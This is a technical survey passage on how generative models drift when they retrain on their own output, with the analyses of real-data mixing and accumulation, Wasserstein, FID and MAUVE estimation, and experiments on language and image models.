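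For example, suppose 10% of the data are real and the stopping time starts at 0.01, then falls to $0.01/2$, $0.01/3$ and so on. A sample from generation 100 has then gone through a total smoothing time of about 0.001 on average, compared with 0.1 if the stopping time had stayed at 0.01.

The paper compares several schedules on a mixture of three Gaussians in the plane, starting from $t_0 = 0.5$, and tracks $KL(Q_t\|P)$ over 50 generations. A constant stopping time makes the divergence level off. Dividing by the generation number drives it towards zero, and dividing by its square does so faster. (This direction of the KL divergence isn't the excess risk.)

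But stopping later makes the score harder to learn, which is why samplers stop early. The average squared size of the score can be as large as $d/(1-e^{-t_0})$ in $d$ dimensions, roughly $d/t_0$. It stays bounded if the real density is smooth enough, but not if the data lie on a thin surface within a larger space, as pictures may well do. For such data, shrinking $t_0$ could easily do more harm by increasing $\delta$ than good by lowering the floor. The paper suggests keeping a small positive $t_0$ in that case, or lowering the real share along with $t_0$. The second option limits how rough the training distribution gets, but the real data then anchor the model less.

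### Reusing the original data

Mixing requires new real data in every generation. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) considers developers who have no new real data but still hold the original dataset. Each generation starts from the previous model's parameters and trains on the same $n$ real examples plus $\lambda n$ samples from that model, so real data make up $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the training set.

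Their theorem is about parameters. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters with the lowest population risk under log loss. With unlimited samples, a chain that starts close enough to $\theta^*$ converges to it if

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{a}\right) < \frac12.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the $W_1$ distance between the best model and $P$, and $a$ is how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak, in the flattest direction. $L$ limits how fast the curvature at a single data point changes as that point moves. By the duality formula for $W_1$, the average curvature over synthetic data differs from the average over real data by at most $L\varepsilon$.

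If the model class contains $P$, then $\varepsilon = 0$ and the condition becomes $\lambda < \tfrac12$, which holds when more than two-thirds of the data are real. This condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether a smaller real share would be enough.

We think any positive share does, at least locally. Take a single parameter. Near the optimum, the log-likelihood of the real data is a parabola with its peak at $\theta^*$ and some curvature $A$. The log-likelihood of the synthetic data has its peak at the current value $\theta_t$, with some curvature $F$. The weighted sum of the two parabolas peaks at

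$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^* = \frac{\lambda F}{A+\lambda F}\,(\theta_t-\theta^*).$$

The fraction is below 1 for every finite $\lambda$. With several parameters, $A$ and $F$ become matrices, and under the usual smoothness conditions the eigenvalues of the corresponding matrix are still below 1. The restriction to $\lambda < \tfrac12$ comes from a conservative step in the proof. But a large $\lambda$ weakens the pull. With nine synthetic examples per real one and equal curvatures, each generation removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

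With finite samples, the chain stays in a neighbourhood of $\theta^*$ whose size is again the error per generation divided by 1 minus a contraction factor, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. For the mean of a Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$, we can calculate where it settles. The long-run squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}\right),$$

which is 1.33 times the first model's error for $\lambda = 1$ and never more than 1.5 times, however large $\lambda$ is. As under accumulation, it can't fall below the first model's error either.

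*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the local result to many models that train on one another's output. Each model $i$ has an amplification factor $\beta_i$, a bound on how much a small disturbance in its synthetic data grows when it retrains. The network is locally stable if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is below 1, where entry $(i, j)$ is $\beta_i$ times the share of model $i$'s synthetic data that comes from model $j$. Each model's shares add up to 1, so this condition always holds if every $\beta_i$ is below 1. For two models that get all their synthetic data from each other, the condition is $\sqrt{\beta_1\beta_2} < 1$, so a pair with factors of 1.5 and 0.5 is stable even though one factor is above 1.

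In this theorem, $\beta_i$ increases with the $W_1$ distance between a model's real data and the output of its suppliers. Wei and colleagues assume that a state exists in which no model changes any more. When the models have different real data, this state generally differs from the one they would reach on their own.

The share of real data needed for a stability guarantee can also depend on how people select outputs. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) let people choose one of $K$ outputs each time and mix the chosen outputs with a fixed reference distribution. They prove contraction in total variation, not in Wasserstein distance, and only when the reference makes up more than $1 - 1/K$ of the mixture, which is 75% for a choice among four outputs.

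### When real and synthetic data both pile up

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) study the hybrid set-up that Turgeman and Tirer also use, in which fresh real data and synthetic data accumulate in one pool. A fraction $\alpha$ of each new batch is real.

They make two assumptions:

- Trained on $n$ independent samples from any distribution in some convex class, the learning method gets within a distance of $Mn^{-p}$ of that distribution. The constants $M$ and $p$ are the same for the whole class.
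- The distance is convex, meaning that the distance from $P$ to a mixture is at most the weighted average of the distances from $P$ to its parts.

The distance between $P$ and $Q_t$ then shrinks to zero at least as fast as a constant times $t^{-\min(p,\alpha)}$, with an extra factor of $\log t$ if $p = \alpha$. But if real data are scarce, the bound falls extremely slowly. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

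To see where the exponent comes from, let $e_t$ be the distance at round $t$. The new model misses the pool's distribution by something of order $t^{-p}$, because the pool grows in proportion to $t$. The pool's distribution in turn misses $P$, because a share $1-\alpha$ of it came from earlier models. Convexity bounds this second gap by the average of their errors, so approximately

$$e_t \le C t^{-p} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{e_1+\dots+e_{t-1}}{t}.$$

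Suppose the errors fall as $t^{-r}$. The average of all past errors is then about $t^{-r}/(1-r)$, somewhat larger than the latest one. Without the first term, the two sides balance when $1-\alpha = 1-r$, so inherited errors fade as $t^{-\alpha}$. If the learning method itself improves more slowly than that ($p < \alpha$), its own rate dominates, and the errors settle at

$$e_t \approx C\,\frac{1-p}{\alpha-p}\,t^{-p}.$$

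The constant grows without limit as $p$ approaches $\alpha$, and the logarithm appears when $p = \alpha$. For $p = 0.5$, reducing the share of real data from 90% to 60% quadruples the bound without changing the exponent.

The proof has a shaky step, which treats the pool as an independent sample from the average of all the distributions that contributed to it. The points are not independent, because the synthetic ones came from models fitted to older parts of the same pool.

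### An exact check

For the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, we can work out the result without that step. Let the first batch hold $n$ real points and every later batch $\alpha n$ real and $(1-\alpha)n$ synthetic ones. If the pool's average is off by $E_{t-1}$, the next batch is off by $(1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$ plus sampling noise $u_t$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Averaging over the whole pool gives

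$$E_t = \left(1-\frac{\alpha}{t}\right)E_{t-1}+\frac{u_t}{t}.$$

When the variance is known, the squared $W_2$ distance and the excess risk under log loss are both proportional to $E_t^2$. The table shows the expected value of $E_t^2$ relative to generation 1.

| Generation | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.12 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.78 | 0.056 | 0.01 |
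| 1,000 | 1.64 | 0.50 | 0.0079 | 0.001 |
| Limit | 1.645 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column for $\alpha = 0$ is plain accumulation, with its π²/6 limit. Any steady supply of real data, however small, eventually brings the error to zero. The typical error falls as $t^{-\alpha}$ if $\alpha$ is below one half and as $t^{-1/2}$ if it is above, as the theorem predicts for $p = \tfrac12$, so the dependence does not slow convergence here. The same is true if the "model" resamples the pool, because the share of the pool below any given value obeys the same recursion. This confirms the rate for $W_1$ in one dimension.

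The table also shows how much the synthetic data increase the error. By generation 1,000 with $\alpha = 0.1$, the pool contains about 100 batches' worth of real points. If those points could be identified, a model trained only on them would have a relative error of 0.01 instead of 0.50.

$W_1$ satisfies the convexity assumption of Wang and colleagues, but $W_2$ doesn't, although they list all Wasserstein distances as satisfying it. Suppose all the real data equal 0, and we mix equal parts of a perfect model and one that always outputs 1. The two models are at $W_2$ distances of 0 and 1 from the real data, which average 0.5, but the mixture is at a distance of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. The square of $W_2$ is convex, and rerunning the argument with squares gives the weaker rate $t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha/2)}$ for $W_2$. The Gaussian mean converges faster than this, so the halved exponent may be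 an artefact of the method.

### The simulation in one dimension

Wang and colleagues tested the rate on a mixture of two Gaussians, one with weight 0.35, mean −2 and standard deviation 0.8, the other with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.3. Each round added 50 real points and enough synthetic ones to bring the real share to a chosen value between 10% and 100%. At 10%, that meant 450 synthetic points a round and a pool of about a million points after 2,000 rounds. One model resampled the pool, and another centred a small Gaussian on each point in it. Both ran for 2,000 rounds, with 50 replicates according to the main text (an appendix lists 100). A small neural generator, trained to minimise $W_1$, ran for 500 rounds.

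In one dimension, $W_1$ is the area between two cumulative distribution curves, so the distance between the model's distribution and the true one could be computed on a grid. A straight line was then fitted to the log of this distance against the log of the pool size. The slopes broadly matched the theory, limited by $\alpha$ when real data were scarce and by $p = \tfrac12$ otherwise.

We find this convincing for moderate $\alpha$ but less so for small $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the theory predicts that $W_1$ falls by only 37% between round 20 and round 2,000, and a curve that flat is hard to distinguish from one that is levelling off. The exact recursion is better evidence that $W_1$ keeps falling.

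### Biased real data

The real data may be unrepresentative, for instance because a web crawl contains too little text from speakers of some dialect. If the bias never changes, the chain converges to the biased distribution at the same rate as before. If developers gradually correct the bias, so that the distance between the real data of round $t$ and the target falls as $t^{-q}$, the model's distance to the target falls as $t^{-\min(p,q,\alpha)}$, again up to a logarithm.

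Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting the data keeps an early bias from persisting. This is true in the limit, but the bias fades very slowly when few of the data are real. In the Gaussian recursion, if only the first batch is biased and all later real data are perfect, 52% of the original bias remains after 1,000 rounds with $\alpha = 0.1$, and 3.6% with $\alpha = 0.5$. If every batch had been entirely real, 0.1% would remain. The bias lasts longer with synthetic data because the models reproduce it in the data they generate.

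They also simulated a bias that fades at a controlled rate, by drawing a shrinking share of the real data from a third Gaussian with mean 3. The observed slopes were again broadly consistent with the smallest of the three exponents.

### What this leaves open for log loss

The theorem doesn't directly cover likelihood, cross-entropy or KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues point out. $KL(P\|Q)$ is convex in $Q$, as the proof requires, but it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which the proof uses to go from $Q_t$ to the pool and from the pool to $P$.

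Convergence in $W_1$ does not guarantee convergence in population risk. One of the simulated models, which resamples the pool, converges to $P$ in $W_1$ but can only output values already in the pool. A new real value has probability zero of being one of them, so the excess risk under log loss is infinite in every round. For Lipschitz losses, the result does carry over to risk, because the gap between a fixed predictor's synthetic and real risk is at most $L\,W_1$, which goes to zero.

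The theorem can still apply to a model trained by maximum likelihood if someone proves that the model converges in $W_1$ at a polynomial rate. The conclusion is then about the model's $W_1$ distance, not its perplexity.

### Why one loop has a floor and the other doesn't

It's tempting to credit the vanishing floor to the old data in the pool, but keeping them is not enough. Suppose that every fit in the accumulating loop had a fixed $W_1$ error $\delta$ instead of one that shrinks as the pool grows. The recursion would then settle where $e = \delta + (1-\alpha)e$, at

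$$e = \frac{\delta}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ this is $10\delta$. In the mixing loop with $t_0 = 0.01$, the error ball around the limit has a $W_1$ radius of $9.6\delta$, almost the same.

Mixing leaves a floor because the training set has a fixed size and the sampler stops at a fixed $t_0$, so every generation adds an error of about the same size, which the real data can only balance. In the accumulating loop the pool keeps growing, so under the first assumption the error of each new fit tends to zero. The floor under mixing would also disappear if the training sets grew so that $\delta$ vanished and $t_0$ shrank to zero at the same time.

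The assumption rules out the common practice of using a diffusion model with a fixed stopping time $t_0$, although Wang and colleagues name diffusion models among the methods with proven convergence rates. Even with unlimited data, such a model stays a positive distance from its training distribution, unless that distribution is a standard Gaussian. A developer who retrains one on more and more data has to keep reducing $t_0$, or the error will again have a floor above zero.

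## How well can drift be estimated from samples?

The theorems on repeated training compare $P$ with $Q_t$ directly, but developers only have samples. Population risk is easy to estimate from held-out examples, provided the examples are real data and the model can compute each one's probability. Wasserstein distance requires only the model's output, but in more than a few dimensions, estimating it takes so many samples that researchers almost always compute something else instead.

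### Averaging the loss on held-out data

The average loss over $n$ held-out real examples estimates the population risk. If the loss has a standard deviation of $s$ across examples, this estimate has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. The number of dimensions in the data doesn't appear in this formula. If a language model's loss per token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across passages, for example, 2,500 passages give a standard error of 0.01 nats. Here $n$ counts passages rather than tokens, because tokens from the same passage tend to be easy or hard to predict together.

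Changes between generations are even easier to measure, because testing both models on the same passages cancels much of the variation between passages. If the per-passage differences in loss have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean change is 0.002.

All this assumes that the loss has finite variance. Suppose a model of the toy language now gives zero probability to "axolotl", whose true probability is 0.01. The model's risk under log loss is infinite, but 37% of test sets of 100 words don't contain the word, and on those the estimated risk is finite.

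### Synthetic data in the test set

Wang and colleagues point out that synthetic content is often hard to identify, so filtering it out of training data is unlikely to be practical. The same goes for test data from the web. Suppose a share $c$ of the test set comes from the drifted model $Q$ itself. On average, its log loss then exceeds that of a perfect model by

$$(1-c)\,KL(P\|Q) - c\,KL(Q\|P),$$

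because $Q$ predicts its own output better than the perfect model does. If $P$ is $N(0,1)$ and the model has half the spread, the two divergences are 0.807 and 0.318 nats. With 20% contamination the gap is 0.58 nats instead of 0.81, and above 72% the drifted model beats the perfect one. The effect on $W_1$ is simpler. By the duality formula, the distance between $Q$ and the contaminated reference is exactly $1-c$ times the true distance.

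A test set collected before generators came into wide use avoids the problem, but it goes out of date.

### Generators without a likelihood

A generative adversarial network turns noise into pictures without computing how probable any picture is, so it has no usable log loss. Some text generators have a similar problem, and researchers often report their "generative perplexity", which is the perplexity a second language model assigns to the generated text. It averages over the generator's output instead of real data, so it is not population risk, and a generator can do well by repeating itself. If the scoring model knew the toy language perfectly, a generator that only wrote "the" would have a generative perplexity of 1.67, compared with 2.05 for real text.

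*Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) therefore also reports MAUVE, a score that compares generated text with human text. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) treats both metrics as surface-level diagnostics because they can improve while the distribution still has large errors.

One can also estimate drift by training a separate predictor on the generated data and testing it on real data. Ivanova, Göksu and Pugeault (2026), in *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery*, did this with pictures of plankton. A classifier trained on real pictures had a macro-F1 of 0.869. When trained only on generated pictures, it scored 0.664 with their own generator and 0.603 with the one they had built on. This test needs no likelihood, but it detects only drift that affects how well a classifier can tell the classes apart.

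### Why Wasserstein distance needs so many samples

The direct way to estimate Wasserstein distance is to put probability $1/n$ on each sample point and compute the best transport plan between the two sets of points. The error depends on how far each sample distribution $P_n$ is from the distribution $P$ it was drawn from. Richard Dudley found the rate $n^{-1/d}$ for $d$ dimensions in 1969, and *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) gives bounds for every dimension. If the tails of $P$ are light enough, the expected $W_1$ between $P_n$ and $P$ is at most a constant times the rate in this table.

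| Dimensions | Rate for $W_1$ | Points for an error of 0.1, leaving constants aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 |
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}\log(1+n)$ | about 8,000 |
| 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 |
| 10 | $n^{-1/10}$ | 10 billion |

(The logarithm makes two dimensions look harder than three, which is an artefact of leaving out the constants.)

The exponent $1/d$ arises because random samples leave gaps. Suppose we divide a unit cube into $n$ small cubes with sides of length $n^{-1/d}$ and place $n$ points in it uniformly at random. Each small cube is empty with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%. The mass that $P$ has in an empty cube must move to points in other cubes, and a fixed share of it must move a distance proportional to the side length. In 2,048 dimensions, the number of features used for FID, a sample ten times as large shortens the sides by only 0.1%.

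Fournier and Guillin note that convergence can be faster for distributions without a density, such as data on a lower-dimensional surface. Images may well be distributed this way, but even with 20 effective dimensions, the estimate would require $10^{20}$ points.

$W_2$ can be harder to estimate than $W_1$ even in one dimension. If half the data lie at 0 and half at 1, the shares in a sample of 100 are typically off by about 0.04. The distance between the sample and the true distribution is then 0.04 in $W_1$ but $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ in $W_2$.

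### Comparing real data with real data

Two samples from the same distribution contain different points, so the $W_1$ between them is greater than zero. For two samples of 100 adult heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, it averages about 1.8 cm. This average falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the size of each sample. The earlier model that replaces every height over 2 metres with exactly 2 metres has a true $W_1$ of 0.004 cm, and each sample would need about 20 million heights for the average to fall that low.

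A real-against-real baseline shows how much of a measured distance could be due to chance. It is the distance between two parts of the held-out real data, computed with the same sample sizes and code as for the model. Computing it for many different splits gives a range of distances, and a model has detectably drifted if its distance lies above that range.

Subtracting the baseline is less reliable. If the model's only error is a shift, sampling adds exactly the baseline to $W_2^2$ on average. If the model has the right mean but half the spread, sampling adds only half the baseline, so subtracting all of it underestimates the drift.

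Published FID baselines between sets of real images can be large. *PanoGAN A Deep Generative Model for Panoramic Dental Radiographs* (2025) reports an FID of 138.4 between 25 real X-rays and 2,000 real ones, compared with 312.8 and 364.5 for two versions of the generator. Ivanova and colleagues report an FID of 10.98 between two sets of 3,000 real plankton pictures and 19.17 for their generator. But the generator's score comes from tens of thousands of pictures, and the baseline for that many would be much lower, so the reported gap understates how far the generator is from its baseline. *HistoFID* (2026) avoids this problem by matching the sample sizes.

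*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) adds a second reference value, the FID between healthy scans and scans showing disease. This gives readers an idea of how large a medically important difference is on the same scale.

### Sliced distances

Transport is easy on a line, where sorting gives the best plan. Sliced Wasserstein distance uses this in any number of dimensions:

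1. Pick a random direction and project every point onto it, which turns each point into a single number.
2. Sort the real and the generated numbers, pair them in order and average the squared gaps.
3. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 to 1,000 directions were sufficient. It cites earlier work showing that, under mild conditions, the number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues, 2022) proves fast convergence rates for log-concave distributions, which include Gaussians. It also shows that the error from using only some directions can shrink as the dimension grows.

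The sliced distance is zero only if the two distributions are equal, but it can make a difference look small. A random direction captures on average $1/d$ of a squared displacement. Projecting the best plan therefore gives

$$d \cdot SW_2^2(P,Q) \le W_2^2(P,Q),$$

with equality for a pure shift. For the two measurements with a correlation of 0.8 that a model makes independent, the left side is about 0.2, while the true $W_2^2$ is 0.42.

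MIND is a sliced distance on image features, multiplied by $3d$ to bring it close to FID in size, so it is no longer a lower bound. It could distinguish a generator's output from real ImageNet images with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. A sliced version of FID, which uses only the mean and variance along each direction, ranked five stages of a model's training about as well as MIND. The gain in that test therefore seems to come from slicing rather than from using information beyond means and variances.

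### Sinkhorn divergence

Another approach makes the transport problem itself smoother. Entropy-regularised transport minimises

$$W_\varepsilon(P,Q) = \min_\gamma\; \mathbb{E}_\gamma\lVert X-Y\rVert^2 - \varepsilon H(\gamma),$$

where $H(\gamma)$ is the entropy of the plan. The entropy term favours plans that spread each point's mass over many destinations. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the best plan by rescaling the rows and columns of an $n \times n$ table in turn until the totals are right. The work grows roughly as $n^2$, compared with $n^3$ for an exact plan.

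The blurring means that $W_\varepsilon(P,P)$ is generally not zero. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) corrects for this by subtracting the cost of transporting each distribution to itself. In the form that Berthet and colleagues use, the Sinkhorn divergence is

$$W_\varepsilon(P,Q) - \tfrac12 W_\varepsilon(P,P) - \tfrac12 W_\varepsilon(Q,Q).$$

This resembles a built-in baseline that compares real data with real data. Berthet and colleagues get better results when they estimate the correction terms from two independent samples, which doubles the number of images needed.

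*Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018) proves that the sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ in every dimension, but with a constant that grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For small $\varepsilon$, *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2019) gives an error bound that scales as $\varepsilon^{-\lfloor d/2\rfloor} n^{-1/2}$. In ten dimensions, dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10 multiplies this bound by 100,000, and bringing it back down takes 10 billion times as many points.

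A large $\varepsilon$ has a different drawback. As $\varepsilon$ goes to infinity, the optimal plan becomes the independent one, and the variances cancel in the subtraction. Only the squared distance between the means remains, so the divergence no longer measures any loss of spread.

### FID is transport between two fitted Gaussians

FID avoids estimating a full distribution. Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photos, turns each picture into 2,048 features. Researchers fit one Gaussian to the real features and another to the generated ones, using each set's mean and covariance. FID is the squared $W_2$ distance between these two Gaussians, computed with the Gaussian formula. By Gelbrich's bound, FID is never larger than the true $W_2^2$ between the two sets of features.

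Any two sets of features with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero. Berthet and colleagues constructed 4,096 weighted points, two for each axis of the covariance, that match the mean and covariance of the real data. They then altered the pixels in 4,096 copies of a single picture to push the features towards those points. FID fell to 11.2% of its initial value and MIND to 31.1%, although every copy still looked identical to the original picture.

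The estimated distance also depends on the features used to compute it. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports a model's distance from the real data as a multiple of the distance for real validation pictures. After training that directly lowered the distance in Inception features, one generator had a ratio of 0.53, which means it scored closer to the real data than the validation pictures did. Its ratio was 7.8 in features from the DINOv2 network and 26 in features from SigLIP.

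Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split FID into contributions from perpendicular directions in feature space by measuring how far the optimal transport plan between the two Gaussians moves points along each direction. They compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real photos from COCO. One of the 2,048 directions, which they interpret as simplicity of composition, accounted for 24% of the FID. Using more sampling steps improved the average score of individual pictures but raised the FID, and two-thirds of the increase lay along this direction. In the direction with the next largest share, the means agreed but the generated pictures had 0.56 times the variance of the real ones. This kind of breakdown is more informative than the total for research on drift because it separates a shift in the mean from a loss of spread.

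### FID's bias

Even a perfect model gets a positive FID when researchers estimate its covariance from a finite sample. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for Gaussian features this bias can be of order $d^2/n$, while the random scatter is much smaller, so repeated estimates can agree closely and all be wrong. In one of their simulations, with 5,000 dimensions, 100,000 samples and a true value of 5, the usual estimator averaged 37.9 with a standard deviation of 0.014.

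The bias also depends on the model, and it can favour one that has lost some spread. Assume $d$ independent Gaussian features with variance 1, a very large real dataset, and a model that shrinks every standard deviation to $s$. By our calculation, the expected FID is approximately

$$d(1-s)^2 + \frac{s\,d^2}{4n}.$$

With 2,048 features and 10,000 generated pictures, a model with any $s$ between about 0.95 and 1 gets a better FID than a perfect model. With 50,000 pictures, the range is 0.99 to 1. FID can therefore improve during the first few generations of a slow collapse.

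One remedy, called FID∞, extrapolates to an infinite sample. If the bias is $a/n$, split $N$ pictures into groups of $N/3$ and $2N/3$, double the estimate from the larger group and subtract the other. The bias cancels:

$$2\cdot\frac{3a}{2N} - \frac{3a}{N} = 0.$$

Chen and colleagues extend this to terms in $1/n^2$ and beyond. They also propose relative Taylor debiasing (RTD), which makes a first guess at the covariance from part of the sample and estimates corrections from separate batches. The table shows the simulation results and the average errors for seven ImageNet generators, measured against an RTD estimate from 300,000 pictures.

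| Estimator | Simulation, true value 5 | Error with 10,000 pictures | Error with 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 37.9 | 3.59 | 0.63 |
| FID∞ | −9.1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.9 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RTD | 4.9 | 101.6 | 0.08 |

FID∞ can overcorrect so much that it gives a negative squared distance, and RTD fails badly on small samples. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD for samples of 50,000 pictures and second-order extrapolation for samples of 10,000. None of these corrections accounts for differences beyond the mean and covariance.

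Even a precise FID estimate describes only one trained network. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of an image generator that differed only in their random seeds and sampled from each ten times. The mean FID was 34.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between networks and 0.14 between samples from the same network. They advise treating differences in FID below about 1.3% as inconclusive. A small rise in FID from one generation to the next may therefore be due to random variation between training runs.

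Separate scores for realism and variety may not detect drift more reliably. In *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of such scores on simple artificial distributions, such as Gaussians with different spreads or mixtures with missing clusters, and every score failed many of the checks.

### Text

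Most language models can compute the probability of a passage, so perplexity on held-out text is usually the simplest measure of their drift. Wang and colleagues use $W_1$ only for their one-dimensional simulations. They use FID for images and held-out perplexity for text.

Distances between text embeddings can be computed without a likelihood. The Fréchet–BERT distance applies the FID formula to embeddings from the language model BERT. The standard version of BERT produces 768 numbers per text, so a sample of 500 texts leaves at least 269 directions with an estimated variance of zero. To avoid this, *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) keeps only the 128 directions in which human text varies most. Drift in any other direction then doesn't affect the score, even if a model develops a quirk that human writers don't have.

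MAUVE clusters the embeddings of human and generated texts and compares how often each kind of text falls into each cluster. It uses KL divergences from mixtures of the two distributions. These are always finite, and losing a rare outcome adds little to them. If each word of the toy language is a cluster and a model replaces "axolotl" with "cat", the KL divergence of the real distribution from the model's is infinite, but its divergence from an equal mixture of the two is only 0.002 nats.

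A perfect MAUVE score is 1, but *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that two samples from the same distribution may score lower, so MAUVE, too, needs a baseline that compares real data with real data. In *SOL* (2026), a fixed model's MAUVE score varied with the number of clusters and, at the standard setting, had not stabilised even with 5,000 texts. MAUVE also did not detect random words at the beginning of a text when the embedding came from the last hidden state of a model that reads from left to right. The paper proposes an alternative based on sliced Wasserstein distances, which did detect them.

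## What have experiments on images and text found?

Experiments on images and text broadly agree with the theory. Models get worse when each generation trains only on the previous one's output, and they degrade much less when real data stay in the training set. The amount of drift is harder to determine, because researchers mostly have to rely on FID or perplexity, and readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same curve.

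### A small language model and Wikipedia

The best-known test, by Shumailov and colleagues, used OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and they fine-tuned the next model on it. They repeated this process until they had nine models trained on synthetic data, and ran the whole experiment five times.

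When no real data was kept, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must mean that perplexity rose by that amount, from 34 for the first model to between 54 and 62 for later ones, a rise in log loss of 0.46 to 0.60 nats per token. Schaeffer and colleagues read a lower plateau off a chart in the 2023 preprint, at 12.5% to 50% above the first model, or 38 to 51. That plateau follows an early peak, which the higher figures may describe, or the 12.5% may belong to chains that kept some real data. At a perplexity of 62, the models still retained half of the 1.22 nats per token that fine-tuning on real text had gained.

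In a second version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the degradation was minor. But these models trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data.

The training loop differs slightly from the replacement loop in the theorems. The prompts apparently came from the original articles in every generation, which tied the synthetic text to real topics. But the continuations came from beam search, which searches for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so the synthetic data were narrower than the distribution the network had learned. Held-out perplexity is computed from the network's own probabilities, before beam search discards most of the options, so it doesn't reflect this narrowing until the next model has learned it.

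Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score the generated text. The output of later generations narrowed toward text to which the first model gave a high probability, but it also included more text that the first model would almost never have produced. Held-out perplexity shows only that the models got worse at predicting real text.

### Faces from StyleGAN2

Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, on photographs of faces. When each generation trained only on pictures from the previous one, visible artefacts grew stronger with each generation. In another loop, the original photographs stayed in the training set and synthetic pictures accumulated alongside them. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, FID in that loop doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

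A doubling of FID is more than the 64% by which accumulation raises the excess risk in the π²/6 theorems. The comparison is loose, since FID does not measure excess risk. But those theorems cover only sampling error, and a generator that adds artefacts can pass those on too. We can't tell from FID alone whether the faces became more distorted or less varied.

### Two crescents, fifty runs

Researchers can estimate Wasserstein distance directly in two dimensions. Bertrand and colleagues did so with the "two moons" data, 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents. They repeatedly retrained a flow model, which turns noise into data through a smooth, reversible motion, and averaged $W_1$ and $W_2$ over 50 runs. Both distances kept growing when the model trained only on its own samples, but stabilised when the original points stayed in the training set, even with one synthetic point for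 every real one.

Lost variety alone can raise $W_2$ no further than the data's overall standard deviation, so growth past that value requires samples to wander or scatter. A companion test with a diffusion model and eight Gaussian clusters showed only narrowing. After 100 rounds of training on its own output, almost all of the model's samples lay very near the centre of a cluster, which adds no more to $W_2$ than the width of the clusters.

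The comparison includes only Wasserstein distances. It could also have reported population risk for the same 50 runs, because flow models of this type have an exact likelihood.

Bertrand and colleagues evaluated image models with FID, precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie close to real ones in feature space, and recall is the share of real pictures that lie close to generated ones. They retrained models 20 times on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs of objects and animals) and on 70,000 faces. Models trained only on their own output diverged on both datasets. In the other runs, each round used all the real pictures plus up to one synthetic picture for every real one. In these runs, EDM, a diffusion model, was stable on CIFAR-10 at every ratio they tried, but on the faces only with fewer than one synthetic picture for every two real ones.

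EDM's precision fell over the rounds while its recall rose. Its images became more varied and covered more of the range of real images, but more of them also fell outside that range. A flow model on CIFAR-10 showed the reverse, with precision rising and recall falling. Models can therefore drift in opposite directions, and FID does not distinguish between them.

FID was computed against the training images rather than held-out ones, so a model that had begun to memorise its training set would have scored well.

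### When the data accumulate

*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three workflows on Gaussians, kernel density estimates (which place a small bump of probability on every data point) and fine-tuned language models. Test loss rose sharply under replacement, while accumulation largely contained the increase.

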